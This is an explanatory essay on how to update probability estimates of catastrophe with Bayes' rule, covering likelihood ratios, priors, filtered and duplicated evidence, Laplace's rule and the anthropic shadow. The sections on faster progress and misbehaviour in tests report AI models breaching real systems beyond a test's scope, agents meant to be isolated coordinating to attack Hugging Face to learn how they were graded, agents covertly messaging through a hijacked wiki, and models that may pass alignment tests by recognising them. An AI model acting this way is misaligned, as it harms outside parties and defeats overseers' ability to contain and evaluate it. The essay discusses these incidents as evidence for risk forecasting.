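# How rational agents should update probability estimates of catastrophic risk

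## What a probability of catastrophe is and how Bayes' rule changes it

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole often estimate their probability. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit Earth in the coming century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens over the same period as high as 1 in 30, while two other researchers think such pathogens are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) ranged from 0% to 100% in one survey, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

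People revise their probability estimates of catastrophe after a technical result or a diplomatic crisis, and sometimes after a bad week or a friend's remark. Which of those revisions are rational, and how large they should be, is mostly a question for probability theory and partly one for psychology. The standard answer begins with Bayes' rule, which dates to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. Applying the rule requires an initial probability and a clear statement of what that probability refers to.

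### Degrees of belief

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a claim a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 to 1, or as a percentage. Somebody with a credence of 0.05 in a nuclear war before 2050 is 5% confident that one will happen. People can have credences about events that don't happen repeatedly. The frequentist tradition bases probability on how often an event occurs in the data, so it handles unprecedented events poorly. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a frequentist may assign probability 0 to anything not yet in the data, whereas a Bayesian starts from a prior credence and so arrives at a probability above 0.

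One way to interpret a 5% credence in something that will happen once or never is as a betting price. A person with that credence should find $5 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Interpreting credences this way also limits which ones can be held together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. They will pay $75 for a $100 ticket on the claim and $30 for a $100 ticket on the negation. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they take the sure loss as a sign that the credences were flawed because they did not sum to 1.

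Betting is an imperfect account of belief. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a bet at any price while being quite sure of winning it, and a ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its holder. The accuracy argument doesn't involve money. It treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, 1 if true and 0 if false, and scores the credence by its distance from that value. Under squared distance, the same pair of credences, 0.75 in the claim and 0.30 in its negation, has a total error of 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. The pair 0.725 and 0.275, which sums to 1, has errors of 0.15125 and 1.05125. It is more accurate in both cases, so nobody who cares about accuracy has a reason to keep the original pair.

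Both arguments concern how credences hang together, and neither can tell anyone whether 5% or 50% is the right credence in a catastrophe. For that, one needs the idea of how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls this the evidential probability and separates it from the credence a person happens to have. (Whether the evidence always picks out a single number is a matter of dispute.)

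### Which event, from what cause, by when

A probability depends on the event it is about. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that rain fell on about 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain that day is close to certain. They make the same point about harm from AI. If each use of a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some injury, a regulator looking at single uses would see almost no danger. With a billion independent uses a year, however, the chance of at least one injury in that year is 63%.

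People use "catastrophe" to refer to at least three different events. Human extinction seems the simplest, but Greaves still qualifies it. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe won't support life forever, so the worry must be about *premature* extinction. It also wouldn't be a disaster if our descendants evolved into another species with lives as good as ours.

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but definitions differ widely on how large. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The influenza of 1918 killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of those then alive, so it meets the lower threshold but falls well short of the higher one. Several surveys of forecasters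 use the 10% threshold and require that the deaths occur within five years.

The widest of the three terms is *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Most writers, including Ord and Nick Bostrom, define it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves argues that if "potential" means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything destroys it. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, yet the takeover is surely an existential catastrophe. She therefore prefers to define the term by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An existential catastrophe is then an event that permanently removes a large fraction of that value, where "large" might mean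 50% or 90%.

This seems right as philosophy, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to compare forecasts. The definition has probabilities inside it, so two people who disagree about whether the dictatorship could fall may also disagree about whether the catastrophe has happened. Death counts are cruder and much easier to check. They also pick out different events:

| Event | Extinction? | Over 10% dead within five years? | Existential catastrophe? |
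|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic on the scale of 1918 | No | No | No |
| A nuclear war that kills 5 billion, followed by full recovery | No | Yes | No |
| A permanent world dictatorship that kills few people | No | No | Yes |
| A pathogen that kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's credence in extinction should never exceed their credence in existential catastrophe. No such rule applies to existential catastrophe and mass death, because each can happen without the other. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilization goes.

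A probability of catastrophe depends on the time span as well as the event. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and about 7% over 75, so the same belief can yield either number. Sienicki and Sienicki call such a probability uninformative without its time span, and they warn against combining estimates with different end dates or outcomes. Yet questions without dates are common. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, specifies the event and the cause but no year. The informal term *p(doom)*, a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, is even less precise because, according to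 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), speakers differ on which outcomes count as "doom".

Causes can also overlap. If an AI system helps escalate a crisis into nuclear war, one forecaster may count the war as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one, and a reader who adds their two figures will count it twice. So when one person says 1% and another says 20%, it helps to check that they are answering the same question before concluding that they disagree.

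### The rule

A *prior* is a person's credence before they take a piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is their credence afterwards. The rule of *conditionalization* says that when a person learns some evidence E for certain, and nothing else, their new credence in a hypothesis H should equal their old credence in H given E. To apply it, they set the probability of every possibility that E excludes to 0 and scale up the rest in proportion until they sum to 1.

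Suppose someone has a 5% credence in a particular catastrophe by 2100. This is like having 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 of which contain the catastrophe. The person then learns of a finding that would turn up in 80% of the futures with the catastrophe and 20% of those without it, or 40 of the 50 and 190 of the other 950. The person rules out the futures without the finding, which leaves 230. The catastrophe occurs in 40 of those, so the new credence is 40/230, or about 17%.

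Odds give the same answer with less work. The odds of a claim are its probability of being true set against its probability of being false, so 5% is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The *likelihood ratio* (also called the Bayes factor) is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here that is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

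posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 4/23, or about 17%.

How much a finding should change a credence depends only on the ratio of its probability in catastrophic futures to its probability in the others. A finding that would turn up in 8% of the catastrophic futures and 2% of the others has a ratio of 4, so it should change a given credence exactly as much as any other finding with that ratio. A finding that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the credence, however dramatic it feels. A ratio below 1 lowers the credence. For example, a ratio of 1/4 would take 5% to about 1.3%.

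Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a medical condition that affects 1 person in 15,000. A certain eye feature appears in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it. Seeing the feature in a patient multiplies the odds of the condition by ten, which raises its probability to about 1 in 1,500.

### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

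The finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 does very different things to different priors:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. They accept the same finding and agree that it quadruples the odds. The pessimist moves to 17% and the optimist to 0.4%, so the gap between them grows from about 5 percentage points to 17. The optimist has updated as much as the pessimist, though the pessimist may well feel that the optimist ignored the evidence. The pessimist's odds are still about 53 times the optimist's, as they were before the finding, because both multiplied their odds by the same number.

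Enough evidence pointing one way would bring their estimates together. Five independent findings of this strength multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the optimist's estimate to 51% and the pessimist's to 98%. After ten, both are above 99%. With only one or two such findings, their estimates will mostly reflect their starting estimates.

Bayesians have no agreed solution to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of the priors, which is how to choose the probability one starts with. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians usually add some version of the principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour one. The principle gives little help with catastrophe because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. An agent who divides the future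 into "existential catastrophe" and "no existential catastrophe" gets a prior of 50% for catastrophe. One who divides it into extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and none of these gets 75%. Neither figure is based on evidence about the world. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore both be consistent, and if one of them is unreasonable, the fault is in their reasons for choosing that prior, not in their arithmetic.

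### A changed risk and changed knowledge

An estimate can rise without the world having become more dangerous. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which lets them put a limit on the chance of an impact this century, but this work did not change the asteroids' paths. Changes in nuclear arsenals, by contrast, can change the danger itself. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the number of warheads fell from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, which plausibly made the worst wars less likely or less deadly. The lapse of arms treaties plausibly has the opposite effect.

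Although a probability is a degree of belief, Greaves discusses one way to make sense of "the risk itself". A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads when the toss is described in everyday terms, even if physics at the smallest scale settles the result in advance. Similarly, when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", he could have been describing the crisis and not only his own state of mind. Such a chance can rise and fall without anybody noticing. Greaves sees a difficulty in saying which level of description determines the chance, so the notion is a little loose, but it is hard to discuss policy without it.

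Greaves's case of a secret lock-in separates the risk from knowledge of it. A dictatorship takes over the world, and advanced AI makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping. When they find out years later, their credence in a ruined future should rise sharply, as conditionalization implies, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Working out what the discovery caused requires a different operation, which Greaves calls counterfactual imaging. One supposes that the discovery happens, holds fixed everything it does not cause, and checks what changes. The regime was already permanent before the discovery, so preventing the discovery would not have protected anyone.

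Many events both change the risk and give forecasters new information. A new arms treaty may reduce the danger, but how much its signing changes a forecaster's estimate depends on what they expected. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 2% with the treaty and 6% without it, and thinks there is a 50% chance it will be signed. Their estimate is 4%, and the signing halves it. A colleague who assigns the same two risks but was already 90% sure of the treaty starts at 2.4%, so the signing lowers their estimate by only 0.4 percentage points. If the yearly risk is steady, an estimate of the risk by 2100 should also fall with each year that passes without a disaster, because fewer years remain.

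Bayesian updating is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a prior or a likelihood directly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters learn slowly how accurate they were, and that good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are difficult to find. The subject also stirs strong feelings, which can shift a credence without any new evidence. Greaves remarks in a footnote that a bad day might make someone massively more pessimistic about humanity's future.

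## Which observations count as evidence about a catastrophe

Forecasters have no past human extinctions to study, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as how fast a technology is improving, what accidents occur, and how governments respond to them. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, an observation is evidence for a catastrophe only if it is more probable in futures where the catastrophe happens than in futures where it doesn't.

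An improvement in AI models should change someone's estimate of the risk of disaster only if they think it is more likely, or less likely, on the way to a disaster than on the way to a long and prosperous future with AI. It is easy to see a new model outperform the last one and become more worried because that is expected before a disaster, while overlooking that it is also expected before a good future.

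Some observations provide little evidence about a catastrophe because people would have reported much the same thing whether the risk was high or low. In a February 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic cited a staff survey about the use of its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk". Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the survey, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

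Other observations are strong evidence for an intermediate step but much weaker evidence for the catastrophe itself. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2030. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% if that happens and 4% if it doesn't, which makes 5.8% overall. They then learn of a finding that is ten times as probable if AI will be doing most AI research by then as if it won't. Their credence in that step rises from 30% to 81%, but their credence in catastrophe rises only to 8.9%. The finding has a likelihood ratio of 10 for the intermediate step but only about 1.6 for the catastrophe, and even certainty about the step would leave the probability of catastrophe at 10%.

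Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point without numbers. They argue that evidence for one step towards extinction does not automatically support the whole path, and that each step needs its own argument. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the point to test scores in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, so a capability score is an input to an estimate of harm and can't replace one.

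### Faster progress

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict about how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October, Google DeepMind's safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

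*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate that the pace has doubled is loose, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. An estimate of about two is therefore not very surprising even if the true speed-up is much smaller, which limits the likelihood ratio.

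The reports concern different companies, so both can be right, and their combined effect depends on the hypothesis. METR's finding is evidence for the claim that AI is greatly accelerating research at all the leading companies, and Google's is evidence against it. If their likelihood ratios were 4 and 1/2, the two together would double the odds of that claim. Google's report hardly bears on the claim that at least one company has such an acceleration under way, because companies without much acceleration would be common whether or not that claim were true. The claim about a single company may matter more for the risk of catastrophe, since a single developer could build a dangerous system.

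The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Something may have changed since October, or AI may have been helping a great deal while the overall pace stayed the same because the remaining problems were harder. Since the remark fits both possibilities, it should change an estimate less than a measurement would.

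Readers of METR's assessment reacted very differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasons that research labour is only one input to progress, alongside computing power for experiments and training, so AI must be multiplying that labour by much more than two, and perhaps by ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which she finds a surprisingly good match. Their figure is weak support for her estimate, given what METR had found about surveys of this kind.

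In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor changes to his estimates because he had already made the major ones. He adds that anyone making a major update now must have been mistaken before. That is not true in general. Someone could reasonably have given a doubling in the pace of AI R&D a 20% chance, and should change their mind a lot after seeing good evidence of it. His better argument is that the evidence was already available. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, and anyone who ignored it made a mistake.

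None of this settles how dangerous the models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

### Misbehaviour in tests

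Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. The model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

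The mere fact that a model reached a real system is fairly weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. The models were being tested for hacking ability without their usual safeguards, and somebody had left a connection open or opened it deliberately. Such accidents could easily happen in a future where people keep AI under control. The models' behavior is more informative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is close to what worries people about more capable systems, so it should have a higher likelihood ratio than the security failure, which is mundane.

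Details mattered even more in the most prominent incident of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Cotra, one of the independent investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few agents that had each broken out separately. The investigation showed that 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. A few separate break-outs would have surprised hardly anyone, whatever they thought about the long-term risk. Someone who thought AI would be easy to control had much less reason to expect coordination on that scale.

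Two people can agree on every fact about a loss-of-control incident and still give it different likelihood ratios, because they disagree about how often such incidents would happen in a world where AI remains manageable. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the AI safety community has largely treated these incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. They propose a middle ground between that community's view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

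Developers also run alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour before it causes harm. When Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought the report represented the evidence clearly in general. A clearly reported result can still be weak evidence, though, if a dangerous model would have produced it too. Suppose an evaluator has a 5% credence that a model is dangerous, and a safe model would pass the test 95% of the time. The value of the test then depends on whether a dangerous model could recognise it and behave well for the occasion:

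| Dangerous model | Chance that it passes | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognise the test | 40% | 2.2% | 39% |
| Can often recognise the test | 90% | 4.7% | 9.5% |

If the model can often recognise the test, a pass is almost no evidence that it is safe. A failure is also weaker evidence of danger than it would otherwise be, because dangerous models then fail only twice as often as safe ones.

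### Incidents that also bring a response

An estimate should take into account both the misbehaviour an incident reveals and any changes people make in response. The misbehaviour is evidence of something already true of the models, while the changes may reduce the danger. Anthropic, for example, was describing changes to its alignment and security practices by the end of August, a month after its first disclosure. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

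Misbehaviour that is promptly disclosed and repaired can raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster with a 5% credence in catastrophe judges that the misbehaviour is twice as probable in catastrophic futures as in others. They also judge that, once such an incident has happened, prompt disclosure and repair are only 0.7 times as probable in catastrophic futures. The combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, which raises their estimate from 5% to 6.9%. If they instead judged the response only 0.35 times as probable in catastrophic futures, the combined ratio would be 0.7 and their estimate would fall from 5% to 3.6%.

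The more difficult a response was, the more it should reassure people. Changing the settings of its own tests is easy for a government institute, which would probably do it in almost any future. An enforceable limit on what companies may build would be harder to impose and therefore stronger evidence, because governments that are going to fail at controlling AI are less likely to manage it. Government action can also be alarming, since officials who bring in emergency rules may have seen something that the public hasn't.

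Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. A warning is better than a disaster that comes without one, so someone who had expected no warnings has some reason for relief, but not much if nobody acts on the warning.

### Signs that do not appear

If seeing a warning sign would raise an estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate, because a sign that is more common in catastrophic futures is missing less often from them. The size of the drop depends on how probable the sign was. If the sign would appear in 60% of catastrophic futures and 20% of the others, seeing it raises a 5% estimate to 13.6%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to 2.6%. If it would appear in only 3% of catastrophic futures and 1% of the others, seeing it still raises the estimate from 5% to 13.6%, but not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 4.9%. In general, the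 drop equals the rise multiplied by the odds of seeing the sign.

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a scientist who doesn't believe in God. If God appeared to her in a tower of flames, she would change her mind, so each moment without such an appearance should make her very slightly more confident in her atheism. Carlsmith also recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, "but only a priori arguments for comfort". Under that policy, alarming experiments raise the person's estimate of the risk but reassuring ones never lower it, whatever the true risk is.

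A worrier can argue that some dangers would give no sign in advance, such as an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. Carlsmith accepts that there may be risks like this. If a danger is of this kind, a calm period is poor evidence of safety, but the worrier also can't treat early signs as good evidence of that danger. Carlsmith objects to people who make no predictions and then claim credit for whatever alarming thing turns up.

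Optimists have the same obligation. Carlsmith lists things that a sceptic about AI risk should expect to see, including steady progress in understanding how models work and an absence of deception or "reward hacking" (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to find out how a test was grading them, which strongly contradicts that last expectation. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading the investigation of the attack, he concluded in *It's worse* (2026) that the evidence had arrived. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for someone who can say beforehand what would count and expects it to come early enough to be useful.

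An absence is also only as informative as the search behind it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three incidents. That search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known ones is a useful check that the method works, though four is a small number: a scan that catches only 60% of incidents would still catch all four about 13% of the time. A search of Anthropic's transcripts also can't reveal much about other companies. (Years without a catastrophe are another kind of absence, with the added difficulty that a catastrophe might have left nobody to notice it.)

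### Evidence that has passed through a filter

Most people never see the raw results of a test, only what researchers chose to publish and what journalists or friends chose to pass on. The relevant likelihood ratio is then the one for the news reaching them, which can be very different from the ratio for the result itself. If news of an alarming result would reach a reader with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.8 when it is not, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A reader who thought the danger had a 5% chance of being real should raise that to 5.6%.

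A likelihood ratio close to 1 can come from tests that are individually quite good. Suppose a single test gives an alarming result 40% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 4. Researchers run 20 independent tests, and the public hears only that "a test" found something alarming. At least one alarming result is almost certain if AI is dangerous, but it is still 88% likely if AI isn't, so the ratio for what the public hears is only 1.14.

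Publishing the number of alarming tests would restore the information. If 8 of the 20 tests were alarming, the results would favour danger by about 500 to 1, but if only 2 were, they would favour safety by about 90 to 1. The same headline could describe either result, so "9 of 43 runs" is much more informative than a report that a model misbehaved in a government test.

Companies filter in the opposite direction. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Both versions are compatible with the same data,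 but someone who read only the public one would have been more confident that the speedup was below two.

Incidents can also go unreported. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, notes that OpenAI apparently knew for many months about one case in which its agents had taken over an old wiki to exchange messages. Such delays make a lack of reported incidents less reassuring. Suppose that in a given period a serious incident has a 50% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. If companies disclosed every incident, a period without news would lower a 5% credence that AI is dangerous to 2.8%. If they disclosed only one in five, it would lower that credence only to 4.6%.

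Filtered evidence is less misleading when people know how it was filtered. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has METR's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, and should give it roughly the weight of a careful witness's testimony.

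### One observation in several articles

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the same day. Lorica and Cotra wrote about the assessment on 6 November, Mowshowitz on 9 November and Brinsa on 10 November. The evidence in all five articles came from one set of measurements, so somebody who read them all might overestimate how much evidence there was.

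Treating repeated reports of an incident as independent evidence quickly leads to absurd results. If the incident has a likelihood ratio of 2, it should raise a credence from 5% to 9.5%. A person who reads ten articles about it and doubles their odds each time will multiply those odds by 1,024 and reach 98%. The likelihood ratio for each new article should be conditional on everything the reader already knows, so for a plain retelling it is almost exactly 1. Brinsa's article has a slightly higher ratio because it adds information about the private report.

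Publication dates can also mislead. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported Anthropic's fourth case on 10 September, and *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) covered the same announcement that day. The headline's "yet another" was true of the disclosures, but anyone tracking the headlines would have thought things were getting worse in September because of an incident from January.

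Separate events can overlap as evidence. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by one outside partner, so they are close to a single observation of how well the industry isolates its tests. They provide more information about the models, because each run was another occasion on which a model might have stopped. The UK institute's test adds further evidence, because a different organisation ran it and had deliberately allowed internet access.

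The same caution applies to other people's alarm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". Clark, Gans and Cotra were all responding to the Hugging Face investigation. A reader who has already updated on the investigation should update again on their three reactions only to the extent that their judgment is itself evidence.

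### Vivid scenarios

A detailed story about how a catastrophe could happen is often more convincing than the bare claim that one might. For example, "AI causes a global catastrophe by 2040" can seem less likely than "an AI company automates its research, the resulting system hides its aims from its developers, and it causes a global catastrophe by 2040". The longer version explains how things go wrong, and each event makes the next seem natural. But it can't be more probable than the shorter version, because whenever the longer one is true, the shorter one is too. Psychologists call the error of judging the longer version more probable the conjunction fallacy.

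The probability of a story falls quickly as steps are added. Sienicki and Sienicki break one kind of path to extinction into six transitions, from a dangerous process involving AI, through real-world harm and failed intervention, to a failure of recovery. If each transition had an 80% chance of following the one before, the sequence, once begun, would have a 26% chance of running to the end. At 60% each, the chance would be under 5%. These probabilities have to be conditional because a weakness that causes one safeguard to fail may cause the next to fail too, in which case multiplying the separate chances of each failure gives a figure that is too low.

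The probability of catastrophe is the total for all the scenarios that end in one, so it can be substantial even when each scenario is improbable. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of 0.5%, add up to 10%. Carlsmith reports that on some days he recalls the usual argument, in which AI systems acquire long-term goals, coordinate to deceive people and then rise up all at once, and thinks that it sounds "pretty specific". That exact story is specific and improbable, but judging the risk of catastrophe by that story alone would underestimate it.

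Hearing one more scenario should usually not change an estimate, unless the scenario describes a route to catastrophe that the listener had not considered. This also applies to reassuring scenarios. They too can depend on several things all happening, such as researchers learning to read a model's intentions, companies agreeing to slow down, and governments enforcing the agreement in time.

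## What survival so far and near misses show

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and humanity has never gone extinct. Both facts are evidence that the risks are low, and the strength of that evidence depends mostly on how long the record is. Some philosophers and scientists also think it matters that nobody could have observed human extinction.

### Laplace's rule of succession

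The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that gives a probability above zero to events that have never happened. Suppose an event has a constant but unknown yearly risk p, and that one begins by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, that comes to 1/(n + 1). The average probability of n + 1 quiet years is 1/(n + 2) by the same reasoning. Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that another quiet year follows n quiet ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that the event happens next year is therefore:

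1/(n + 2)

If the event has already happened in s of the n years, the same method gives (s + 1)/(n + 2).

In the 81 years since 1945 there has been no nuclear war between nuclear powers, so the rule gives 1/83, or 1.2%, for the next year. Other starting dates and other events are just as defensible:

| Event and starting date | Record | Next year | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between nuclear powers, after 1945 | 0 in 81 years | 1.2% | 47% |
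| The same, after the first Soviet test in 1949 | 0 in 77 years | 1.3% | 49% |
| The same, after the Cold War ended in 1991 | 0 in 35 years | 2.7% | 67% |
| Any use of nuclear weapons in war, 1945 included | 1 in 82 years | 2.4% | 72% |

Starting in 1949 makes sense because there was only one nuclear power before then. Someone who thinks the Cold War was too different from the present to be informative might start in 1991, which more than doubles the estimate for next year. The last row changes the *reference class*, the set of cases counted as similar to the one in question.

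The choice of time unit also affects the estimate, mainly over long spans. The rule gives a 50% chance of a nuclear war between nuclear powers in the next 81 years if each year counts as a trial, but about 33% if the whole period since 1945 counts as a single trial.

These figures are high partly because the prior is so pessimistic. Someone who applied the rule with no record would put the probability of such a war at 50% within a year and 99% within 81 years. Decades without one have lowered the estimate a lot, but few people who knew anything about how governments behave would have started with that prior. Another common prior, which puts more weight on risks close to 0% and 100%, gives 0.6% for next year instead of 1.2%. None of these figures is an estimate of the risk of global catastrophe, since two countries could exchange a few weapons and kill far fewer than 10% of humanity.

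### Counting catastrophes that did happen

A forecaster can rely less on the prior by choosing a reference class that contains some catastrophes. Since 1500, about 11 wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. With this many events, Laplace's rule and the plain frequency give similar annual rates, 2.3% and 2.1%. The frequency of such events is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people they kill, so an event that kills 10% has about a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year and a 5% chance in the next 25 years.

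Historical rates are also an uncertain guide to future risk. Records from earlier centuries probably miss many disasters, and there have been fewer large ones since about 1950. Better food production may have made famines permanently rarer, but the decline in large wars could easily reverse. A forecaster therefore has to judge which past centuries most resemble the next one.

The trend does not extend to extinction either. If it did, the probability of an event that killed everyone would be about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, each year. At that rate, the chance that our species would have survived for 200,000 years is less than one in a hundred million billion. Either the most extreme disasters are much rarer than the trend suggests, or humanity has been extraordinarily lucky.

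### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, take the possibility of luck seriously. They argue that the historical record makes deadly events look rarer than they are because of an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises when some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists estimate the rates of natural disasters largely from traces left on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash.
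2. A severe enough disaster would have killed all observers, or prevented any from evolving in time to study it.
3. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find no recent disaster of that severity, whatever the true rate is.
4. Nothing protects the future in the same way, so such a disaster can still happen at its true rate.

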